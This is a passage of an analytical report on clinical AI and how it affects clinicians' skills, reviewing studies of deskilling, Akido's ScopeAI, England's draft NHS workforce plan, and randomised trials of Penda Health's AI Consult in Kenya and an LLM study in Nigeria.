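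Misleading explanations significantly reduced students' accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve it, as students scored 23% with them and 21% with no explanation. Guessing would have scored 20% if the questions had five options, as is common in such exams. The questions were evidently far too hard for these students, so the trial provides little evidence about learners who know enough to use a correct explanation. Among students given misleading explanations, confidence also did not reliably indicate whether an answer was right.

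The students had the explanations in front of them when they answered the questions. Their scores are therefore evidence that novices follow bad explanations, as in the single-session experiments on deference, but not evidence of mis-skilling. A test a month later, without AI, could show whether the students had learned the false reasoning.

A randomised trial by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closer to measuring learning, but in software engineers. The 52 engineers did a task with or without AI and then took a quiz. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. Because the trial covered only one task, it doesn't show whether engineers who use AI for years eventually catch up. Doctors' training also includes supervision and exams that the trial did not.

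Ke and colleagues proposed in Nature Medicine in 2026 that AI can cause never-skilling in medical education. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat calls the proposal a risk model and research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. According to JMIR, Nan Liu, one of the researchers, and his team think never-skilling could happen in three ways: students may never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers, may not learn when to check its output, or may lose the habit of noticing their own uncertainty. Liu also sees signs that AI can improve skills if it makes students work for the answer, for example by asking them questions.

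The study of Norwegian endoscopists comes closest to a longer study of trainees, but they had started training before they used AI. None of these studies followed junior lawyers, who learn much of their trade by researching cases and writing first drafts, both of which LLMs can now do. A law firm could test the effect by assigning recruits to do this work with or without AI for their first year, then asking all of them to find the flaws in an unfamiliar brief, including citations of real cases that don't support its argument.

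### How skill loss would affect the catch rate

An endoscopist who is worse at finding adenomas without AI will probably miss more of those that the AI fails to mark. Neither colonoscopy study measured this directly. If so, the share of the AI's misses that endoscopists catch would fall over time, even if the AI and their trust in it stayed the same.

A hospital might not notice if its reviewers got worse at catching an AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and reviewers keep 98% of its right answers. If they catch 40% of its 50 errors, 30 remain and the team is right 95.1% of the time. If they catch only 20%, 40 errors remain, a third more, but the team's accuracy falls by just one percentage point, to 94.1%.

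Skill loss can also make AI look more useful than it is. In the earlier break-even example, a reviewer who was right 85% of the time alone and caught 40% of the AI's errors needed an AI that was right at least 78% of the time. If the reviewer's solo accuracy drops to 75% and the catch rate to 30%, the AI needs to be right only about 66% of the time to break even. A hospital that compares AI with its current staff working unaided would count making up for lost skill as a benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this problem in the randomised trials.

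Never-skilling would take longer to show, because today's senior doctors and lawyers learned their work before AI could do it and can still correct trainees who rely on it too much. Vaishya and Vaish worry that surgical trainees may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. As their seniors retire, those trainees would check the AI and teach the next group. Mis-skilling could be even harder to correct, because asking reviewers for their own opinion before they see the AI's does not help if they have already learned its mistakes.

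### Are all the old skills worth keeping?

Some skill loss may be acceptable if the benefits of AI are large enough. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) sums up the case for accepting it as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but adds that others may worry about a biased AI making mistakes on a massive scale without supervision. A specialist quoted in The Hospitalist says that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways, mostly to society's benefit, but that none could previously deskill "our attention, our creativity, and our reason".

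Grover, writing about medical education, argues that some never-skilling (trainees never learning a skill in the first place) is almost certain, because insisting that people do by hand what a safe automated system can do is inefficient. On this view, educators should decide which skills to drop, which to keep at a basic level for safety, and which new skills to teach for overseeing AI.

AI is often compared with calculators. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial, recalls fears in the 1960s that calculators would destroy pupils' mathematical skills. These fears proved unfounded, partly because schools adapted to preserve core skills. The example therefore supports continued practice without the machine as much as it supports giving skills up. The comparison is also limited because medical and legal AI sometimes answers a well-posed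 question wrongly, which a calculator hardly ever does.

A skill is worth keeping if people need it to catch the AI's errors or to carry on when the AI is unavailable. A lawyer loses little by forgetting how to format citations if software does it reliably, but a lawyer who can't tell what a case decided can't check the AI's account of it. In colonoscopy, doctors need to be able to spot growths for both reasons. Budzyń and his co-authors, whose study did not count sessile serrated lesions, agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that deskilling could be worse for these flat growths, which take more effort to spot.

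### AI-free practice

The remedy doctors most often propose is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend switching the system off for periods of routine work or simulation, and tracking performance with and without AI separately. Vaishya and Vaish want trainees to make their own diagnosis and plan before they see the AI's, and then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. They also want periodic exams without AI. Their model is aviation, where the US regulator tells airlines to keep up pilots' manual flying skills. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence.

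These proposals are based on analogy and theories of learning, not on trials showing that AI-free practice preserves skill. The Polish study was an unplanned test of them. After AI arrived, the endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it, far more than most of these proposals would require. If AI caused the drop in detection, this much practice did not prevent it. If something else was the cause, the study is not evidence that experienced endoscopists need AI-free practice.

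Deliberate practice might work better than switching the software off. The Polish endoscopists did not find out which adenomas they had missed on AI-free days. A trial could assign some clinics to use AI all the time and others to add sessions in which endoscopists search recorded examinations unaided and then see what they missed. After a year, researchers would compare how many adenomas each group found without AI, and how many it found that the AI had failed to mark.

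Practicing on recordings would also avoid putting patients at risk. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients out of every 100 when they used AI, so turning it off for practice would mean missing some of those polyps. Trainees may have the greatest need for practice without AI, but their patients also gain the most from its use.

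## Why do employers and governments want less skilled staff with AI, and what do critics fear?

Employers and governments want less skilled staff with AI because doctors are scarce and expensive and many patients see no doctor at all. Critics fear that these workers will miss more of the AI's errors than doctors would and give it worse information, and that poor patients will get this kind of care while everyone else still sees a doctor. Much of the disagreement arises because supporters usually compare less trained workers using AI with no care, while critics compare them with doctors.

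### Shortages, cost and access

Akido (2026), a Los Angeles company that runs clinics around its own AI system, supports its plans by citing the Association of American Medical Colleges' projection that the US could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* sets out the company's argument that the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030, that training alone cannot fill the gap, and that computing power is the only limit on how many visits AI can provide. That last claim is true only if no doctor has to check the visits. If a doctor approves each one, the limit is how fast doctors can review them, and the quickest way to raise that limit is to review less carefully.

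Some doctors think checking AI's work matters less than it used to. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, told the New York Times that AI was already outpacing physicians at diagnosis (Kolata, 2026, *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*). Krumholz has co-founded two start-ups that use AI to interpret medical data.

The need is easiest to see among homeless people. In a University of California, San Francisco survey, nearly a quarter of homeless Californians had needed medical care in the previous six months but not received it. Only 39% had a primary care provider. Both figures come from CalMatters' January 2026 article on Akido's work in encampments and shelters, *Can AI help make homeless Californians healthier?*

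In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, the economist David Autor argues that AI could help more people make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid professionals. He thinks this would make those services cheaper and create more well-paid jobs for people without elite degrees. It would also reverse the effect of earlier computers, which took over routine office work but made elite experts more valuable, because somebody still had to make the difficult decisions. He points to nurse practitioners, US nurses with a postgraduate degree who can diagnose and prescribe, as evidence that such a shift can work.

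But Autor expects AI to extend expertise that people already have, not to let beginners do high-stakes work. A nurse practitioner usually has at least six years of university education, while a US medical assistant often has a year of training or less. His argument therefore supports shifting doctors' work to nurse practitioners much more strongly than shifting it to medical assistants.

### How ScopeAI works

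Akido's system, ScopeAI, relies on people with little or no medical training. In the version CalMatters describes, an outreach worker takes a tablet or laptop to a patient and starts an interview. ScopeAI transcribes the conversation and suggests questions, which change as the patient answers. When it has enough information, it proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor elsewhere reviews the proposals, usually the same day, and approves or changes them, or arranges to see the patient if the case is complex. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a clinic version in which a medical assistant conducts the interview.

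Akido demonstrated ScopeAI with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. After several follow-up questions, it suggested chronic lung disease or chronic bronchitis as the diagnosis, and proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. A remote doctor could check whether this plan fits the transcript, but would find it harder to notice what the transcript leaves out. Swollen ankles, for example, would point towards heart failure. If the patient didn't mention them and the outreach worker didn't think to look, neither the AI's plan nor the doctor's review would take them into account.

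In September 2025, Akido's chief technology officer, Jared Goodner, told MIT Technology Review that the company was focusing on how to "pull the doctor out of the visit". By July 2026, Akido was promising "a real doctor spending more time with each patient" and featuring a physician who uses ScopeAI in encampments herself. It is unclear whether the company has changed how it staffs visits or only how it describes them.

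Akido's own figures make the newer account hard to interpret. Its head of safety net programmes told CalMatters that each street medicine doctor used to have about 200 homeless patients at a time and now has about 350. If the doctors work the same hours, each patient gets about 43% less of their time. Doctors could still spend more of that time face to face if ScopeAI has taken over enough of the routine questions and paperwork. But Akido also claims five times more face-to-face time per visit. If both figures describe the same doctors, and their hours and number of visits per patient haven't changed, they must previously have spent no more than about 11% of their working time with patients. The announcement doesn't specify whose time it counts, so the five-fold figure may instead come from other clinics or include time with a medical assistant.

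### What Akido has shown so far

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Akido had not run studies comparing patients' outcomes after ScopeAI visits and ordinary ones. The company has since reported that, in its street medicine programme, 63% of patients were still in care after six months and emergency department use was 55% lower than "national rates". Akido describes no control group and doesn't say whose national rates it used. People who accept care from a street team and stay with it may differ from those who don't. Given these figures, ScopeAI may have helped a great deal, or the street teams may have helped while the AI added little.

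Akido also told CalMatters that the right diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99% of the time. This figure is not the *a* in the team-accuracy formula, because somebody still has to choose among the three and the treatment also has to be right. The figure also depends on how Akido decides which diagnosis is right. If it counts the one that the reviewing doctor approved, a doctor who approved everything would give ScopeAI a perfect score.

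A trial could randomly assign patients to a ScopeAI visit or an ordinary one, then have independent doctors re-examine them a few weeks later without knowing which kind of visit each patient had. In encampments, where the ordinary visit might never happen, the trial would also need to count the people each approach failed to reach.

### What critics fear

In the experiments described earlier, less experienced readers usually left more of the AI's errors uncorrected, which supports the fear that less skilled staff will check its work less well. ScopeAI keeps a doctor at the end of the process, so catching errors doesn't depend only on the outreach worker. But the doctor reviews a case that the AI has already framed, usually without meeting the patient, and the outreach worker, who did meet the patient, may not know enough to challenge the AI.

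A separate problem is that poor history-taking makes the AI itself less accurate. Ranji points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that LLMs diagnose well in simulated studies when given a structured summary of the patient's clinical information. Clinicians learn to write such summaries, and deciding what to include is part of making the diagnosis.

In a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, LLMs given complete written scenarios named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the scenarios named one only about a third of the time. Some left out important details, and some didn't pick up the right suggestion when the model made it. ScopeAI should do better because it prompts for the details, but users may still leave out details that nobody thought to include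 in the prompts.

Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, told CalMatters about treating a patient for scabies. He would normally use a wash, but the patient had no access to a shower, so he chose tablets, which required a second dose a week later. Feldman had to decide whether to give the patient the second dose right away, knowing it might be lost or stolen, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find the patient again. He thinks neither an AI nor a doctor who hadn't seen where the patient lived could have made that decision.

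The example is stronger evidence against remote doctors than against outreach workers. An outreach worker who visits the encampment every week may know more than a doctor about showers and stolen medicine, and ScopeAI could ask about both. Steve Good, whose organisation planned to use the system in San Francisco shelters, expects outreach workers to have more time than a hurried doctor to build trust. A patient who trusts the interviewer may give a fuller history. Whether that makes up for a lack of medical knowledge would need to be tested, and the answer probably differs between scabies and chest pain.

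Critics fear a lower tier of care partly because of who gets these systems first. Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, wrote in the Guardian that companies should not experiment on homeless or low-income patients. Akido began using ScopeAI in Los Angeles encampments in 2023 and has also used it with ride-share drivers in New York. In January 2026 it planned to add centres for women and girls who are or have been in custody. The same error may also harm homeless patients more than others because, as Feldman points out, someone who reacts badly to a drug may have no easy way to reach the doctor who prescribed it.

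Akido responds that these patients get care sooner. That is a reasonable defence if the alternative is no care, as it was for many people in the California survey. It weakens once a temporary arrangement is so cheap that nobody pays for anything better. Akido now plans to use ScopeAI in all 100 of its clinics, so its patients will no longer be mainly people without other options. If better-off patients then see a doctor in person while homeless patients get remote approval, the critics will have been right about the two tiers, even if both groups are better off than before.

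### England's workforce plan

In England, the last Conservative government published a workforce plan for the National Health Service (NHS) in June 2023, as Full Fact's *Health minister was wrong to claim the Conservatives didn’t produce an NHS* confirms. The Labour government rejected the plan's aim of raising staff numbers by 60% by 2037 as unworkable, according to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*. Pulse reports elsewhere that Labour's own 10-year health plan foresees fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected, though with better training. The Health Foundation explains that the government expects to manage with fewer people through a better mix of skills within teams and technology that frees up staff time.

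In May 2026, the Financial Times reported on a leaked draft of the new NHS workforce plan. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, the draft calls the 2023 targets "a path to financial ruin" and proposes that staff numbers grow by 1.1% to 2% a year instead of 2.6% to 2.9%. Over ten years, the workforce would grow by 12% to 22%, compared with 29% to 33% at the earlier rates. The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people, so the lower rates would mean roughly 110,000 to 320,000 fewer staff by then. This fits the "hundreds of thousands" that Anas Nader attributes to the leaks in *It will take more than an AI tool*. Nader, a former NHS doctor whose company sells staffing software to hospitals, wants the plan to favour specialised tools that support staff.

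AI accounts for only part of the difference, because the government also expects to treat more people outside hospital. According to the draft, AI could "completely substitute" for some roles. It could also frame a consultation, highlight the patient's level of risk and pick out key information. These last three uses resemble ScopeAI's work. They would give clinicians the AI's view of a patient before they had formed their own, which makes them more likely to anchor on it.

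The draft NHS workforce plan includes more general practitioners (GPs), so it does not simply replace doctors with less trained staff. *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* (Dean, 2026) reports that the NHS might need up to 49,000 more GPs by 2035. The planned growth in nurses would fall from between 170,000 and 190,000 over a decade to 50,000, according to the Royal College of Nursing's press release *NHS workforce plan 'must be paused'* (2026). If both figures are right, the NHS would have relatively few extra nurses to take over doctors' work and would depend more on AI to save its existing staff time.

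The draft also argues that a 50% increase in doctors over the past decade has not improved access or outcomes. The extra doctors may still have helped, because an older and sicker population might have waited much longer without them.

*NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026) is the reply of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union. Its workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, said AI can help doctors but not replace them. He doubted that the NHS could carry out the plan when some of its institutions still struggle with decades-old technology. He also said that many doctors, including fully qualified GPs, are underemployed or unemployed. If so, England is short of money for posts as well as people to fill them, and a shortage of doctors is a weaker argument for using AI there than in a Californian encampment. The BMA has an interest in more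 jobs for doctors, but its claim about unemployed GPs may still be true.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) was more measured in its June response to another press story about the plan. Its president, Mumtaz Patel, said that AI could support clinicians if the NHS introduced it with strong governance and clear standards, but must not replace investment in people and training. She also wanted the NHS to strengthen existing training for generalist doctors before adding new roles without clear training pathways.

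The same month, six organisations, including the BMA and the RCN, asked the government to pause the plan because it risked overstating what AI would save in the near term. The King's Fund, a health policy think tank, calls lower staff growth a valid political choice but wants the government to back it with realistic, evidence-based assumptions about productivity.

The plan is now well over a year late. The government first meant to publish it in summer 2025, then in spring 2026. In July 2026 the health secretary, James Murray, said the work was "largely done", while his department's most senior official linked the latest delay to the prime minister's departure, according to Pulse. On 3 December, PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported that publication was expected in the new year. The final version may therefore differ from the leaked one,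 including on AI.

### Replacing doctors without AI

Health services replaced doctors with other staff long before LLMs, and the results varied with the type of work. A 2018 Cochrane review by Miranda Laurant and colleagues combined 18 randomised trials in which nurses did work usually done by primary care doctors. Patients of nurses probably had similar or better health outcomes and were slightly more satisfied. Nurses' consultations were probably longer, which reduces any saving from using them. Nearly all the trials took place in high-income countries, with trained nurses who often had clearly defined tasks.

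David Chan and Yiqun Chen found the opposite in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In their 2022 working paper, *The Productivity of Professions*, they used the fact that a patient's chance of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician depended partly on who was on duty. Nurse practitioners kept patients in the department 11% longer than physicians did, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days. The extra care cost more than the hospitals saved on wages. However, performance in the two professions overlapped a great deal, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

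A plausible explanation for the difference is that emergency staff must work out which of many possible illnesses is causing a patient's symptom, while a nurse managing diabetes already knows the diagnosis. Gillian Leng made a similar distinction in her 2025 review for the UK government of physician associates, who do some of doctors' work after about two years of postgraduate training. She recommended that they not see undiagnosed patients except under clear national protocols. She found that evidence on their safety was limited, and saw no convincing case for either abolishing the role or leaving it unchanged.

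The older research suggests that substitution is safest to try in follow-up visits for known conditions, but ScopeAI assigns the first conversation with an undiagnosed patient to someone with less training than a physician associate. Its supporters could reply that the AI supplies the missing knowledge. None of the older research tested this, so trials of [less trained clinical staff with AI] matter more for judging clinics where AI guides the staff.

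### What a lower catch rate costs

Suppose a doctor catches 60% of the AI's errors and a less trained worker catches 20%. Both rates are invented, and the gap between them is wider than in most of the earlier experiments.

| AI accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors left by the doctor | Errors left by the less trained worker | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
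| 99% | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

With the more accurate AI, replacing the doctor adds four errors per 1,000 cases instead of 40. An employer could reasonably accept four more minor errors in return for shorter waits, but not four more missed heart attacks.

The calculation assumes that the AI is equally accurate whoever uses it, that both reviewers keep the same share of its right answers, that neither becomes less careful as the AI improves, and that all errors are equally serious. The first assumption is doubtful if the less trained worker also takes the history. If missing details reduce the AI's accuracy from 99% to 97%, it makes 30 errors and the worker leaves 24 uncorrected, while the doctor still leaves four. The gap grows from four errors to 20, mostly because of the worse history.

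The assumption about right answers matters even more when the AI is very accurate. If the doctor keeps 99% of the AI's right answers and the less trained worker keeps 96%, the worker changes about 30 more right answers to wrong ones per 1,000 cases, compared with four extra errors from weaker checking. This is a realistic concern, because physicians outside radiology rejected more right advice than radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment.

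The table also leaves out access to care. In a hypothetical example using Akido's caseloads, each patient needs one decision, the AI is 90% accurate, and reviewers keep all of its right answers. Doctors using AI see 200 patients and make eight wrong decisions. If less trained workers check the AI instead, the service sees 350 patients and makes 28 wrong decisions. Sixteen of those affect the original 200 patients, eight more than before. The other 150 patients, who would otherwise have had no care, get 138 right decisions and 12 wrong ones.

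Most people would probably accept that exchange if the errors were mild. But an employer could instead replace some doctors with less trained workers and still see only the same 200 patients. Those patients would suffer the eight extra errors, while the savings would go to whoever pays the wages. The case for substitution is therefore much stronger when the savings fund more care than when they are used to cut the budget.

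### Removing the reviewer

Once an AI is very accurate, a weak reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct. An employer who replaces doctors with cheaper reviewers may therefore later remove the reviewers too.

Utah has already taken this step for one narrow task, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic does this without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot started with about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances. A clinician has already diagnosed these patients and chosen their drugs, so the AI has less to decide than ScopeAI does. It still has to detect reasons not to renew, such as a new side effect or another drug that interacts badly. If it misses one, nobody reviews the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

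As a safeguard, Utah had doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI worked alone. This would reveal frequent mistakes but would probably miss rare, serious ones. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 250 did.

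## What happens when less trained clinical staff work with AI?

In general clinics, less trained staff seem to make fewer documented errors when they work with AI. But a large randomised trial in Kenya did not find a clear benefit for patients, and a Nigerian study comparing less trained staff with doctors found that AI barely narrowed the gap between them.

Most studies compare staff who have AI with the same kind of staff without it. That is the right comparison for a clinic that has no doctor and is deciding whether to buy AI, but an employer who wants to replace doctors needs to know how less trained staff with AI compare with the doctors. Suppose nurses alone choose the right treatment for 60% of patients, nurses with AI for 70%, and doctors for 85%. A trial that compared the two groups of nurses would find that AI helped, but replacing the doctors with nurses who use AI would mean 15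 more wrong treatments per 100 patients.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

The best evidence on adding AI comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers do most of the clinical work there. In Kenya, they have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor present.

In February 2024, Penda added a button to its patient record software that sent the officer's notes to OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o and displayed its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from that summer in which officers had pressed the button. In 62% of the visits, the officer changed nothing afterwards. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes at least partly reflected that advice in 67 of them (58%). By the researchers' count,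 officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

These percentages are not really comparable, so they don't show that officers preferred bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the AI had mostly failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "adopt" such advice by leaving the notes alone, but had to change them to adopt beneficial advice. Most officers changed nothing, which could explain much of the gap.

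In January 2025, Penda released a new version that checks the notes without a button press whenever an officer finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication. A green tick means the AI found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose to read. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but can overrule.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by Penda and OpenAI, which paid for it. From late January to mid-April 2025, about half of the officers at 15 clinics, chosen at random within each clinic, had the tool. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the study's table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. From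 March onwards, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that AI prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So even with AI, the physicians found errors in about half of the treatment plans. Some of that may reflect how the physicians made their ratings, since two who read the same notes agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether the treatment was wrong.

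The physicians also judged what officers wrote down, which may differ from what the officers did. An officer who had always asked about a patient's other medicines but started recording the answer only after an alert would seem to have improved. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, more than any other kind, which may mean that officers asked more questions or that they recorded more of the answers.

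The software did little in its first month. Treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could have been chance, and officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. This pressure probably helped patients when the alerts were right, but it also gave officers a reason to comply with alerts that were wrong.

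During the study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI, and did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers learned to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But the officers may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Testing them without AI could distinguish between these explanations.

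Physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the AI's final rating of the treatment was green. An officer who took a green rating as proof that the plan was sound would have made many omission errors.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% did not respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

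### The randomised trial

A trial with patients' health as its main outcome followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The trial had no comparison group treated by doctors, so it can't show whether clinical officers using AI could replace them.

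The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing whether the officer had AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

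The raw rates slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted ratio favours working with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as in an invented example with two clinics:

| | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) |
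| Both clinics | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failure is common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Penda's patients were also split unevenly. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, that would explain the reversal. The statistical model also allowed for differences between officers, so an officer with unusually many failures had less influence on the result.

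The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it is too imprecise to show that AI helped. The interval runs from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkably large effect for on-screen advice. They also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and with only 196 failures across the trial, most clinics had too few for their estimates to differ much from it.

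The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. The earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so many of the officers without AI had probably used it before. If they had learned anything lasting from it, the trial would understate AI's value.

Officers with AI wrote better notes. When the physicians rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on findings like these rather than on the main outcome.

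Officers could copy the AI's text into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean better decisions. The trial found no clear change in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or drugs for malaria, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the LLM.

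### What officers did with the red alerts

The trial also shows how officers responded to the AI. The physicians reviewed 1,000 visits with a red alert and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. They also recorded whether the officer followed it. The labels on the trial's flow diagram, matched to its published totals, give this breakdown:

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
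|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Under-reliance was by far the more common problem. The physicians considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified, and in 701 of those the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. At most 67 of the 701 involved neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions (89%) were failures to follow good advice in full. Some of these decisions may have had an explanation that the notes left out, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

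Over-reliance was rare mainly because unsafe advice was rare. When the AI gave unsafe advice, officers followed it at least partly in 25 of 42 cases. They followed unsafe advice in full about as often as good advice, although they were more likely to reject unsafe advice outright. If only outright rejection counts as catching an error, they caught 40% of these errors. The figure could be as high as 79% if every officer who followed part of the advice dropped the unsafe part. Both estimates are based on only 42 cases.

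A warning to distrust the AI would probably have made these officers ignore even more good advice. But the 1,000 alerts don't show how often a green tick misled officers. In the earlier study, green verdicts often accompanied treatment errors, so omission errors may have been much more common than the commission errors in the table.

### A comparison with doctors in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares less trained staff with doctors who saw the same patients. In early 2025, 21 community health extension workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on basic and preventive care, and they may be the only clinicians available in rural areas. Each worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and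 revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient without seeing either version. Later, the physician judged both versions without being told which was which.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. With AI, that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. AI reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine from 38% to 36%, but led workers to order more tests that the physicians thought useless. Yet the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's feedback, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them provide better care.

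The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the AI's suggestions to follow. The AI made almost four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

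Abaluck and colleagues also tested the fear that less trained staff give AI worse information. They replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's and ran the LLM again. Suggestions on tests and prescriptions that pointed towards the physician's plan rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, so better history-taking would have helped, but not much. Even with the physician's description, the LLM made more than one suggestion per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan.

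Most of these measures assume that the physician was right. Laboratory tests gave an independent check, and the physicians did less well on it. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had the condition, but physicians, workers alone and workers with AI all failed to order a test for nearly all of them. Physicians did waste fewer malaria tests, ordering them for 24% of patients, compared with 54% for workers alone and 50% for workers with AI, in a dry season when fewer than 3% of patients tested positive.

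An LLM advised one worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before treating the patient. The worker responded by deleting the test, which would have come back positive, and keeping the drug. This is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance in the usual sense, because the advice was right and the worker apparently misread it.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that an LLM enables a health worker to perform as well as a doctor, but the 64% overstates what would happen if these workers practised alone. They said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. The physicians also had test results that the workers lacked when writing their plans, and a second physician would have disagreed with some of the first one's decisions too. There is other evidence that doctors improve care in this setting. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by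 Okeke (2023), in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved the quality of care and patients' health.

### Why the Kenyan and Nigerian results differ

Kenyan reviewers thought that AI improved officers' plans, while the Nigerian physicians saw almost no change. The studies differed in their AI tools and staff, and also in how they measured quality, since the Kenyan reviewers read notes while the Nigerian physicians had examined the patients themselves.

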